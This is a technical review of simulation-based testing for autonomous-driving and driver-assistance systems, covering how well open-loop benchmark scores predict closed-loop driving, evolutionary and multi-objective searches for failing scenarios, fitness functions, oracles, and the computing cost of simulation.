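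One exception was a model called SafeDrive. It had the best collision and drivable-area scores of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but it came fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. *iPad* (2025) found a similar pattern among 20 checkpoints saved while training a single model. Checkpoints with better overall and progress scores on recorded data tended to drive better, while those with better collision scores tended to drive worse. One possible reason is that recorded cars cannot react to the model, so hesitant driving looks safe and cutting in never makes another car brake.

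The 0.90 does not seem to carry over to other simulators. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the NAVSIM scores of six models beside their results in three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving data. DrivoR had the highest NAVSIM score, 93.7, but scored only 0.349 out of 1 in AlpaSim, while py123d_garage scored 88.6 on NAVSIM and 0.774 in AlpaSim. The rank correlation with the NAVSIM score is about −0.6 for AlpaSim, 0.3 for HUGSIM and 0.1 for Odyssey. The AlpaSim figure is biased against open-loop testing, because the two best models there had trained in that simulator. None of these correlations is precise with only six models, but together they give little reason to rely on the 0.90.

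A correlation across models can help a developer choose between two models, but it doesn't identify the scenarios in which a particular model will fail, which is what a tester searching for failures wants to know.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers a single manoeuvre, the turn at a junction. Four current models planned the turn successfully in 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's recorded examples. In the three reconstructed simulators, the same models passed 9% to 68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles.

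One of their measurements isolates the effect of the closed loop. They placed py123d_garage at positions the human driver had reached inside junctions and checked where its plan would put the car two seconds later. The planned point fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of images, compared with 12% when the model continued from positions it had reached by itself. The model and the measure were the same in both cases, so testing only from the human's positions would have made the model look several times more reliable than it was.

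The researchers also intervened in individual turns. Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. For turns the models had failed, the researchers corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while the same rotation in a random direction rescued three. Errors this small would barely change an average over a drive, but they decided whether the car completed the turn when they occurred in the wrong place and the model did not correct them.

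NAVSIM's second version is meant to narrow the gap without running a full simulation. It adds a second plan, which the model makes from images rendered in advance near the position the human driver reached four seconds later. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between this two-stage score and closed-loop results in another simulator, nuPlan, particularly for learned planners. But the four models in the turn experiment scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version and still failed many turns. The extra images cover positions near the human's path, and a model's own mistakes may lead it elsewhere.

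Surveys of the field reach similar conclusions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary because they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the system recovers from them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accepts NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence but recommends adding at least one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

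Closed-loop results also depend on the controller. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a plan can score well in open loop even if its intermediate points are hard for a controller to follow. When Gao and colleagues replaced the controller in Odyssey with one like AlpaSim's, their model passed only half as many turns. A failed drive therefore does not always mean that the network planned badly, and testing the network alone cannot reveal a poor match between plan and controller.

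The turn results probably overstate the gap for driver assistance, because lane keeping does not usually involve turning at junctions, and a car that drifts on a straight road has more room to steer back. In Odyssey, four of the models passed 33% to 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long straight stretches. Gao and colleagues built their own model from openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and follows the car ahead but was not designed for turns at junctions. Further training on recorded human driving raised its pass rate on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%, and training that included positions the model had reached by itself raised it to 76%.

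## How does a search find scenarios in which the system fails?

A network's errors on recorded images are a poor guide to which drives will fail, so a tester has to run simulated drives, which often take a minute or more each. The tools that Zhong and colleagues survey choose the next drive in several ways, including Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. Many use evolutionary search, which keeps a small set of scenarios, drops the least dangerous and makes altered copies of the rest.

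### The evolutionary loop

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, applied this method to PeVi, a camera system from the supplier IEE that warns the driver about pedestrians.

1. Encode the scenario as numbers. PeVi's tests had five: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's starting position along and across the road, the direction of walking, and the walking speed (3.5 to 18 km/h).
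2. Draw a first population of ten scenarios at random from the permitted ranges.
3. Simulate each scenario and score it with one or more fitness functions.
4. Select parents. In a binary tournament, the algorithm draws two scenarios at random and takes the better one.
5. Recombine the parents' numbers to produce new scenarios.
6. Mutate some of the new numbers by adding a random amount, usually a small one. A number that leaves its range goes back to the nearest limit.
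7. Simulate the new scenarios, keep the ten best of old and new together, and return to step 4 until the time runs out.

For continuous numbers such as speeds, step 5 often uses simulated binary crossover. It turns two parent values p₁ and p₂ into

c₁ = ½[(1 + β)p₁ + (1 − β)p₂] and c₂ = ½[(1 − β)p₁ + (1 + β)p₂],

where β is a random number, usually close to 1. With parent speeds of 13 and 15 m/s and β = 1.1, the new speeds are 12.9 and 15.1 m/s.

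The tester should also save every failing scenario as soon as it occurs, because later generations can push it out of the population.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

Suppose a car notices a pedestrian standing in its path 25 metres ahead, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At speed v it needs 0.5v + v²/16 metres to stop, so the remaining gap is

g(v) = 25 − 0.5v − v²/16.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result | Verdict |
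|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 15.0 m | Stops 10.0 m short | Pass |
| 13 m/s | 17.1 m | Stops 7.9 m short | Pass |
| 15 m/s | 21.6 m | Stops 3.4 m short | Pass |
| 16 m/s | 24.0 m | Stops 1.0 m short | Pass |
| 17 m/s | 26.6 m | Hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s | Fail |

If the first population contains tests at 12, 13 and 15 m/s, all three pass. A pass-or-fail score cannot rank them, so the search amounts to guessing until a test fails. If the score is the gap instead, selection keeps the 15 m/s test, a mutation raises its speed to 16 m/s, and the gap shrinks to one metre. Another small increase produces the crash. Even the first few scores give a good estimate of where failure begins, since a straight line through the gaps at 13 and 15 m/s reaches zero at 16.5 m/s, and the true limit is about 16.4 m/s.

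If only speed varied, a tester could try every speed. A score helps more when speed, trigger distance, walking speed and direction all vary and only a few combinations are dangerous.

Fitness functions also have weaknesses. The measured distance to the pedestrian is zero in every crash, so it is the same for a light touch and a severe impact. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) compares several tools, including AV-Fuzzer, which avoids this problem by subtracting the distance the car needs to stop from the distance it can travel without hitting anything. This difference is the same quantity as g(v), which falls further below zero the worse the crash is.

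A score can also lead the search away from a failure. If a pedestrian sets off when the car is 30 metres away and takes two seconds to reach its path, a car travelling at 15 m/s that fails to brake arrives at the same time. At 25 m/s, the car passes 0.8 seconds before the pedestrian gets there, so a higher speed makes this test less dangerous. Keeping several scenarios and occasionally making large mutations helps the search escape such dead ends.

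Yang and colleagues point to another problem, which is that the minimum distance reflects only the closest encounter in a scenario. In their example, a car at a T-junction brakes for an oncoming vehicle that turns across its path and stays five metres away from it. The car then brakes again for a vehicle that joins the road ahead, and stays seven metres away. The minimum distance is five metres, so the second encounter doesn't affect the score. To fix this, they use a neural network that estimates the danger from the whole sequence of positions and speeds.

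### Several scores at once

For PeVi, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues minimised three scores: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest time to collision, and the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the zone in which PeVi must raise a red alert. Adding the scores together would require deciding how to weigh metres against seconds. It would also steer the search towards one best test, whereas engineers usually want to see several dangerous combinations.

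The alternative is to compare tests without combining their scores. If lower scores F₁ to Fₖ mean more danger, test p dominates test q when

Fᵢ(p) ≤ Fᵢ(q) for every i, and Fᵢ(p) < Fᵢ(q) for at least one i.

Suppose test A comes within 0.5 metres of the pedestrian with a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, B within 1.5 metres with 0.4 seconds, and C within 2 metres with 1.3 seconds. Both A and B dominate C. A comes closer to the pedestrian but B has a shorter time to collision, so neither dominates the other and both are non-dominated.

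NSGA-II, the standard algorithm of this kind, puts all non-dominated tests in a first front, then the non-dominated tests among the rest in a second front, and so on. It then fills the next population front by front. If a front is too large for the remaining places, NSGA-II takes the tests with the greatest crowding distance, meaning those whose scores lie furthest from their neighbours' scores. This keeps the population from filling up with near-copies of one test.

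Each PeVi simulation took about two minutes on a laptop, so the 150-minute limit allowed roughly 75 drives per search. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran each search 40 times. They also trained neural networks to predict the three scores, which let the search skip scenarios that were unlikely to survive selection. This reduced the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. The version with predictions did slightly better on average than plain NSGA-II, and its worst run was much better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that 40 runs were too few. Their later studies detected clear differences between other algorithms with only 15 and 20 runs, so the gain from adding predictions was probably modest. Training the networks also required 1,000 simulations, which took about 33 hours on top of the 150 minutes.

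PeVi only warns the driver, and in these tests the car and the pedestrian both moved at constant speed, so none of the three scores depended on whether PeVi detected the pedestrian. The search found demanding situations, and PeVi's output then showed whether it had handled them. In the published example scenarios, PeVi missed a pedestrian directly ahead or detected the person very late. An expert at IEE confirmed that the company's manual tests had not included such scenarios.

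### Describing the regions where a system fails

A list of failing tests does not show what the tests have in common. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) addressed this with decision trees, which divide scenarios into groups by one parameter at a time. They tested an emergency-braking system in PreScan, varying the road shape, rain or snow, fog and visibility as well as the five numbers describing the car and pedestrian. A test failed if the system detected, with more than 50% certainty, a pedestrian in or near its field of view, but the car still hit the person at more than 30 km/h.

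In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios failed. The failure rate was 2% on straight roads, ramps and the tightest bends. It was 69% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres when the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more and within a certain range of directions. This group contained about a fifth of the scenarios but more than 60% of the failures.

The algorithm runs NSGA-II for five generations inside each group where most scenarios fail, builds a new tree from all the results so far, and repeats. Building the tree requires no extra simulations. Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, plain NSGA-II found 411 distinct failing scenarios (about 27 per run), and the version with trees found 731 (about 49 per run).

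During the search, the average size of a failing region fell from 17.2% to 3.5% of the input space. The share of failing scenarios that the tree classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. This share was measured on the same scenarios used to build the tree, so it does not measure how well the tree would predict new failures.

One of the scores in this study, the car's speed at impact, still had a plateau, because every drive without a collision scored −1. In the braking example, the drives at 15 and 16 m/s would both score −1. Until the first crash, the search had to rely on its other two scores, the pedestrian's distance from the field of view and the certainty of the detection.

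Three IEE engineers found the regions understandable. Curved roads were dangerous because the pedestrian entered the camera's view late, which suggested using a wider camera angle or adding a second camera. An early decision tree had not marked curved roads as dangerous, and this led the team to find an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output that had caused some collisions to count as passes.

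A search that concentrates on these regions could also miss a rare but serious fault elsewhere, because a group in which 2% of scenarios fail gets no further tests of its own.

### Failures caused by interacting features

Two features that work correctly on their own can fail when combined. For example, adaptive cruise control may send a command to accelerate with the vehicle ahead while pedestrian protection sends a command to brake, and an integration component must select which one to apply. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for such failures in two versions of an IEE system that combined these two features with emergency braking and traffic-sign recognition.

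They created a separate objective for every pairing of a branch in the integration component's code with one of five safety requirements, such as stopping at a stop sign. Each objective gives a drive a score from 0 to 3:

- Above 2, the drive has not reached the branch.
- Above 1 and up to 2, it has reached the branch, but the integration component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one.
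- Above 0 and up to 1, such a replacement has occurred, and the score falls as the car gets closer to breaking the requirement.
- At 0, the car has broken the requirement.

Within each stage, the formula x/(x + 1) converts distances to a common scale, so three metres becomes 0.75 and one metre becomes 0.5. This gives the search a value to improve long before a violation occurs.

NSGA-II works poorly with so many objectives, because almost every test is the best at something and few tests dominate others. The researchers' algorithm, FITEST, keeps only the test closest to meeting each remaining objective. Once a test meets an objective, FITEST stores the test in an archive and removes the objective from the search. The population shrinks as objectives are removed, so the search needs fewer simulations. In preliminary trials, an existing many-objective algorithm with a fixed population of 50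 needed more than 24 hours for ten generations.

FITEST found an average of 5.9 interaction failures in one system and 7.2 in the other, over 20 runs of 12 hours on each. Without the stage for unsafe replacements, the averages were 2.1 and 2.8. When the search aimed only to execute every branch, they fell to 0.4 and 1.8, even though every run did execute all the branches, so covering the code is evidently much less effective than searching for violations.

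A failure counted as an interaction failure only if the same scenario passed when the responsible feature ran alone. This check matters because the formula for unsafe replacements also gives zero when the feature and the integration component issue the same command. IEE's experts reviewed four randomly chosen failures and confirmed that all four were interaction failures they had not known about.

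### Roads for lane-keeping tests

In lane-keeping tests, the points that describe the centre of the lane often serve as control points for a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. With a Catmull-Rom spline, the piece between control points P₁ and P₂ also depends on their neighbours P₀ and P₃:

P(u) = ½[2P₁ + (P₂ − P₀)u + (2P₀ − 5P₁ + 4P₂ − P₃)u² + (3P₁ − P₀ − 3P₂ + P₃)u³], for u from 0 to 1.

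A mutation moves one control point, which changes only the road near it. Suppose the points lie on a straight line, 20 metres apart, and one moves sideways by h metres. The tightest radius of the resulting bend is 80/h metres, so a car at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 5h m/s², to follow it. A one-metre shift requires 5 m/s², which is possible on a dry road, but a two-metre shift requires 10 m/s², slightly more than ordinary tyres can provide. The car might still get through by cutting the bend within its lane, but any system that holds its speed would certainly fail if the shift were much larger.

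Road generators therefore need validity rules. The road usually has to stay inside the map, must not cross itself, and must not bend too sharply. A generator can discard an invalid road before simulation, which takes almost no computing time compared with simulating a drive. Contests for lane-keeping test generators have applied such rules. *Deeper at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition* (Helali Moghadam, Borg and Mousavirad, 2021) describes a multi-objective search entered in one of these contests.

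AsFault, a 2019 tool by Gambi, Mueller and Fraser, evolves road networks in the BeamNG simulator. Its fitness function rewards roads on which the car moves far from the centre of its lane. The tool was used to test the simulator's built-in driver and DeepDriving, which uses a neural network to perceive the road.

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella introduced in 2020, searches for the boundary between passing and failing. Each member of its population is a pair of very similar roads, and the search looks for pairs where the car stays in its lane on one road and leaves it on the other. In the braking example, such a pair would be a test at 16.3 m/s, where the car stops 0.2 metres short of the pedestrian, and one at 16.5 m/s, where it hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s. A second objective favours pairs that differ from those already in an archive, so that the search covers many parts of the boundary.

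Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained lane-keeping network with a poorly trained one by looking at the boundary roads, where each network began to fail. Nearly all of the well-trained network's boundary roads broke civil-engineering guidelines, so it began to fail mostly on unrealistic roads. The poorly trained network's boundary included many realistic roads. Counting failures alone could have missed this difference, because a search that can generate unrealistic roads can make either network fail.

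### Crashes that no system could avoid

The same difficulty arises in emergency braking. At 17 m/s, the car in the example needs 18.1 metres to brake, so it would have stopped in time if it had reacted within 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5. At 20 m/s, braking alone takes the full 25 metres, so above that speed even an instant reaction cannot prevent the crash. A search that rewards severe impacts will still move towards the highest speed in its range, and may report many crashes from which we learn nothing about the system.

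A simple calculation can filter out crashes that braking could not have prevented. If a car is travelling at speed v and can brake at rate b, braking can prevent the crash only if v²/(2b) is less than d, the distance to the pedestrian when braking could begin. It is fairer to measure d from when the pedestrian first became visible than from when the system noticed them, because otherwise a system that notices every pedestrian too late would have all its crashes classed as unavoidable.

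Swerving, other vehicles and blocked views make it harder to judge in general whether a collision was avoidable. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) mentions a search by Calo and colleagues specifically for avoidable collisions. They treat a collision as avoidable if the same driving system would have escaped it with different path-planner settings. Finding such settings is direct evidence that a better decision existed, but it requires further simulations for each crash.

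Who caused the danger also matters. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that a driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users, and that its designers should include this in the conditions for which they build it. They concede that no known method can define those conditions completely. Unavoidable crashes can still be informative. For example, the emergency-braking study suggests warning drivers to slow down on curved residential roads, where the brakes may not save a pedestrian.

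A crash in the simulator does not by itself mean that a warning-only system has failed. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) repeats the PeVi tests and labels critical scenarios and safety violations separately. A critical scenario is a collision or a near miss, meaning a distance of at most one metre or a time to collision of at most half a second. It is a safety violation only if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. If PeVi did detect the pedestrian, the tester still has to check whether the warning left the driver enough time to react.

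Oracles can also be too lenient. One that checks only for collisions and lane departures would pass a car that never moves, so a test should also require progress along the road. Tang and colleagues describe a broader oracle by Jahangirova and colleagues that combines 26 measures of driving quality.

### Counting different failures

Once the search has found the crash at 17 m/s, small mutations will produce more crashes at 16.9 and 17.1 m/s. They all happen because the system reacts slightly too late, and fixing that would remove them all. The number of failures therefore depends on how different two tests must be to count separately. The avoidable crashes in the example lie between about 16.4 and 20 m/s. A tester could report 37 failures in this range if speeds must differ by at least 0.1 m/s, but only four if they must differ by at least 1 m/s.

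In the emergency-braking study, two scenarios were distinct if they differed in road or weather, or by "a significant margin" in at least one continuous parameter. The same rule applied to both algorithms, so the 731 and 411 failures are comparable, but they are not counts of separate faults. The tools in the survey by Zhong and colleagues measure diversity in several ways, including the distance between inputs and how widely the inputs spread, while some rely on the researchers' own judgement.

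FITEST's count is easier to interpret because each failure is tied to a specific requirement and branch of the code. However, FITEST needs access to part of the system's code, which a tester of a finished product may not have. An end-to-end network such as DAVE-2 has no comparable branches, so testers of lane-keeping systems usually compare the roads or the car's behaviour on them.

### Frameworks that connect the parts

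Much of the work in building such a search is connecting a simulator, a driving system and an algorithm that were not designed to work together. Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) present *OpenSBT*, an open-source framework with standard interfaces for these parts, so a tester can replace one without rewriting the others. They used it to test emergency braking in CARLA and, with the supplier DENSO, in PreScan.

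*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes its use in an automated valet parking project, where it also produced and analysed the test results automatically. The tester still has to specify the scenario and the fitness function. In the braking example, the tester must decide whether the search may go above 20 m/s and whether a harder impact counts as a better test.

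## Why does simulation take most of the testing budget?

Running a scenario takes far longer than choosing the next one, which usually means changing a few numbers. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, timed both steps using the AWSIM simulator and Autoware, the open-source driving stack behind Autoware Mini, on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Drawing a scenario at random took less than 0.1 seconds, while running it took 103 to 155 seconds on average, depending on the traffic. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, describe the same imbalance for two industrial prototypes of emergency braking.

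### What the computer does during one test

As a rough formula, one simulated drive takes

t_sim = t_start + (T/Δt) × (r + p + a)

where t_start is the time needed to start the programs and load the scene, T is the length of the drive in simulated seconds and Δt is the time step. The other three terms are computing times per step: r for rendering the sensor data, p for the physics and a for the driving system.

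Starting a simulation can take a long time. Ito and Azumi restart both AWSIM and Autoware between scenarios, and they consider this fixed delay a bigger obstacle than computing speed. Their processor and graphics card were each about half busy or less, which fits that view. They recommend keeping the simulator running and resetting it automatically, though an incomplete reset could affect the next test.

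Rendering time grows with every frame and every sensor. Run time rose linearly with the number of frames in both *Car-STAGE* (2025), a tool for producing simulated sensor data, and CARLA's standard interface, although each extra frame took less time in Car-STAGE. Adding lidars slowed the two about equally.

Detailed vehicle physics can be fast. Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, run a racing car's software with a high-fidelity model of the vehicle at up to three times real speed. Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking test took 30 seconds in CARLA and 16 in a simpler simulator, which gave Autoware Mini the true positions of obstacles and moved the car with the bicycle model. Simulated lidar, the perception software that processes it and detailed physics therefore seem to account for about half the time in CARLA,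 although the two simulators may also differ in how fast they start.

The driving system runs at every simulation step, so a slow component can add a lot of time to a test. For instance, the snowfall model from Lambertenghi and colleagues' road tests takes 35 seconds per lidar scan. At ten scans per second, it would add almost two hours to a 20-second drive.

The drive also has to last long enough for a failure to develop. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that 10 to 20 simulated seconds were enough to capture a collision and its effects on other road users. Some failures take longer to confirm. *STCLocker* (2025) describes a search for deadlocks, where several self-driving cars wait for each other and none can move. The simulator has to keep running after the cars stop, because they might only have paused.

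Finally, simulators crash. Sorokin and colleagues therefore built in an automatic restart, and Ito and Azumi had to repeat one of 50 runs in one experiment after an infrastructure error.

Simulators often run slower than real time. Ito and Azumi's set-up simulated 0.38 seconds of driving per second of computing with one other vehicle on the road, and only 0.20 seconds with 16 vehicles. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its longest CARLA run took over two hours to simulate a few minutes.

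### Fewer frames make a test faster but coarser

CARLA users generally set the time step to 0.05 seconds, and the default in the game engine Unity is 0.02. Sorokin and colleagues chose 0.15 for CARLA after preliminary experiments. If each step takes 0.1 seconds to compute, a 20-second drive takes 40 seconds to simulate with a time step of 0.05 seconds and about 13 seconds with a time step of 0.15.

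| Time step | Steps in the drive | Computing time | Distance per step at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 133 | 13 s | 2.1 m |
| 0.05 s | 400 | 40 s | 0.7 m |
| 0.02 s | 1,000 | 100 s | 0.3 m |

A long time step can hide a failure. If a car passes half a metre from a pedestrian at 50 km/h, with both treated as points, and the step is 0.15 seconds, the two nearest recorded positions could both be about 1.2 metres from the pedestrian. An oracle that requires a distance of at least one metre would pass the drive if it checked only the recorded positions.

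The driving system also receives fewer images, at most 6.7 frames per simulated second with a time step of 0.15 seconds. *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (2020) gives ten frames per second as a rough minimum for basic driving and recommends more for sudden events.

If the simulator does not wait for the driving system, a slow computer gives the system fewer frames and can change the outcome of the test. A slow simulation can cause the opposite problem. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) describes a simulation that ran slower than real time while the control software followed the computer's ordinary clock. The software sent far too many throttle commands per simulated second until the researchers synchronised the clocks.

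Making the simulator wait for each command avoids both problems, but a network that needs half a second to respond then appears to respond instantly. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes how to restore this delay. The simulator measures how long the network takes and, if that exceeds one time step, keeps applying the previous command for the steps the network missed.

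### The cost of a campaign

The total computing time of a test campaign is

C = N × (t_sim + t_over) × R

where N is the number of tests, t_over is the overhead of choosing and scoring each test, and R is the number of times the campaign is repeated. Sorokin and colleagues' highway search in the detailed simulator averaged 70 tests in six hours, or about 309 seconds each including overhead. They ran it six times, for a total of 36 hours.

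Two studies, the deadlock search and *MoDitector* (2025), measured the parts of this time separately. The deadlock search ran on a server with an Nvidia L40 graphics card. *MoDitector* describes a search for crashes caused by one chosen module of a driving system. The last column below shows how many more tests would fit into the same budget without the overhead.

| Method | Overhead per test | Simulation per test | Extra tests with no overhead |
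|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios, deadlock study | 4.0 s | 52.9 s | 8% |
| DoppelTest, deadlock study | 4.6 s | 45.3 s | 10% |
| *STCLocker* | 9.5 s | 61.9 s | 15% |
| *MoDitector* | 3.3 s | 172.8 s | 2% |

An infinitely fast test generator would therefore allow only 2% to 15% more tests. Doubling the simulator's speed would give STCLocker 76% more tests. For Ito and Azumi, a faster generator would make no noticeable difference, because scenario generation takes less than a thousandth of the total time.

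Guidance can also change how long the drives last. An average STCLocker test took 14.6 seconds longer than a random one, but only 5.5 seconds of this was overhead. The other nine seconds came from longer simulations, mainly because the cars had to stand still for a while before the oracle could identify a deadlock. A search for collisions might shorten the drives if the simulator stops on impact.

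Better tests can shorten the search for failures even if generating them takes just as long. Ito and Azumi made the other car start close to the junction and set off as the ego vehicle approached. The share of runs with a close encounter rose from 40% to 80%, and the average time to find one fell from 260 to 110 seconds. These figures come from 25 runs with the change and 25 without, and a close encounter was not necessarily a failure.

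Choosing a test can take as long as running it, or longer. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), a logic program plans the manoeuvres before a lightweight simulator runs them. Simulation took the most time in every scenario except one that required a complex sequence with two consecutive lane changes, where planning did. *CARLA-GS* (2026) uses a large language model to invent dangerous situations. Reasoning and producing the vehicle's path take 50 to 60 seconds, about as long as the CARLA run that follows, which usually takes less than a minute. One round of reasoning may serve several tests, which would reduce the time it adds to each.

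The factor R accounts for repeated runs, which are needed because both the search and the simulator can give different results each time. If testers repeat only the drive, the overhead is not repeated, and the total time is N × (R × t_sim + t_over). Running each drive five times would raise simulation's share of STCLocker's time from 87% to 97%.

Testers can also avoid repeating some simulations. Klück and colleagues' genetic algorithm doesn't re-simulate a scenario that passes unchanged into the next generation. Six searches, each with five generations of 40 scenarios, took between 837 and 1,024 drives instead of at least 1,200. This saving depends on the first result being reliable.

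### Run times in published studies

The times below range from under half a minute to about half an hour. Most include the overhead, which makes little difference at this scale.

| Study | Test | Graphics card or computer | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2016 | Pedestrian warning, PreScan | Laptop | About 2 min |
| Ul Haq and colleagues, 2021 | Lane keeping, PreScan | – | About 30 min per scenario |
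| *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) | Traffic scenarios, CARLA | RTX 2080 | About 3 min |
| *MoDitector*, 2025 | Motorway and junction scenarios, CARLA | – | 176 s |
| *STCLocker*, 2025 | Deadlocks, CARLA | L40 | 71 s |
| Ito and Azumi, 2026 | Junctions, AWSIM | RTX 4090 | 103–155 s |
| Sorokin and colleagues, 2026 | Emergency braking, CARLA | RTX 4090 | 30 s |
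| Sorokin and colleagues, 2026 | Car cutting in, CARLA | RTX 4090 | 28 s |
| Sorokin and colleagues, 2026 | Highway lane change, BeamNG.tech | RTX 4090 | 320 s |

The half-hour figure for Ul Haq and colleagues is 350 hours divided by 700 scenarios. It probably overstates the length of a single drive, since one scenario could include the autopilot's drive and drives by up to three networks.

Newer hardware has not made tests consistently shorter. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 took at least as long as the pedestrian-warning tests of 2016, despite running on much faster machines. One likely reason is that researchers have used the extra speed for more detailed scenes and complete driving stacks. On the same computer, Sorokin and colleagues' highway test took more than ten times as long as their braking test, so the choice of scenario, simulator and driving system can matter more than the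 graphics card.

The whole study used about 480 hours for 27,000 runs, or 64 seconds per run. That average includes many runs in the simpler simulators, where each run took about 16 seconds for emergency braking, 15 for the car cutting in and 80 for the highway. In the detailed simulator, only 60 to 90 tests fit into a six-hour highway search.

Run times also limit which testing methods are practical. Klück and colleagues needed 978 tests to cover every pair of parameter values and 21,418 to cover every combination of three. At 30 seconds per test, the first set would take about eight hours and the second more than a week.

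Model-level testing is much faster because it doesn't run a simulator. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) altered images of handwritten digits until a neural network misread them, taking an average of 0.33 seconds per failing image. One emergency-braking drive in CARLA takes about 90 times as long, one highway drive almost 1,000 times as long, and either may end without a failure. Testing a network that processes road images would take longer than testing one that reads tiny digit images, but it still wouldn't need the simulator. The time saving disappears if the method rarely finds failures. In the same comparison, DeepXplore took 77 seconds per failing digit because it found so few.

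### What can run in parallel

Separate scenarios do not depend on each other, so different computers can run them at the same time. This applies to random tests, repeated campaigns and the members of one generation in an evolutionary search. But the time steps within a closed-loop drive have to run in order, and an evolutionary search needs the scores from one generation before it can create the next.

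With W simulators, a generation of P scenarios takes about ⌈P/W⌉ × t_sim, where the brackets mean rounding up. Sorokin and colleagues' highway search had a population of ten, so its 60 to 90 tests made up six to nine generations. Ten simulators could run each generation in a little over five minutes instead of 53, and seven generations would take about 37 minutes. An eleventh simulator would be idle. The total computing time C would stay the same, since each of the ten computers would run for a tenth of the time.

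These figures assume that all drives take equally long. In practice, nine simulators may sit idle until the slowest drive ends. An algorithm can avoid this by choosing a new scenario whenever a simulator becomes free, using the scores available so far. A larger population would also keep more simulators busy, but the algorithm would then choose more tests before it could use any of their results. Random testing doesn't depend on earlier results, so it can keep any number of simulators busy, which gives it an advantage when computers are plentiful and time is short.

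One computer may be able to run more than one simulator at once. Ito and Azumi's runs used less than 9 of the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so two might fit, although they would share the processor and slow each other down somewhat.

Several computers can also share one simulation. *D-AWSIM* (2025) describes how three machines together simulated up to 240 vehicles and delivered the data to Autoware within a target of 100 milliseconds. Sharing the work makes larger traffic scenes possible, but it would help little in a short test with one pedestrian.

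### Faster simulators and what they leave out

The largest speed-ups come from leaving out sensor simulation. Waymax and GPUDrive, two simulators for planning research, run many traffic scenes at once on a graphics card or similar chip. They represent road users as simple boxes and do not render realistic camera images, so they can test a planner but not a network like DAVE-2. The simpler simulators in Sorokin and colleagues' study similarly give up realism for speed, and they miss failures that depend on perception or detailed physics.

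Learned simulators still produce images, but they do much of the computation before testing begins. CARLA-GS reconstructs a street from recorded video using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. Reconstructing a scene of 100 frames from three cameras takes about two hours on an RTX 4090, but rendering new images afterwards is fast. Spread over 100 tests, the reconstruction adds 72 seconds to each, which is more than the CARLA run itself usually takes, but over 1,000 tests it adds only about seven. A tester who wants many variations of one junction could therefore benefit, while one who needs a different road for every test would need a new recording and reconstruction each time.

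## Does guided search find more failures than random scenarios in the same time?

Simulation takes up most of the time, so a guided search and a random generator can run roughly the same number of drives in an hour. Guided search therefore finds more failures only if a larger share of its drives fail. This is often the case, but the advantage shrinks when researchers count distinct kinds of failure instead of every failure, and a second group that repeated one prominent experiment did not find the advantage.

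### Why random testing is hard to beat

Random testing draws each parameter at random from its permitted range. This adds almost no overhead, and any number of drives can run in parallel. If a share p of the possible scenarios fail, random testing needs 1/p drives on average to find the first failure. The probability of finding at least one failure in N drives is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Share of scenarios that fail | Average drives to the first failure | Time at one minute per drive | Drives for a 95% chance of a failure |
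|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 5 minutes | 14 |
| 4% | 25 | 25 minutes | 74 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 299 |
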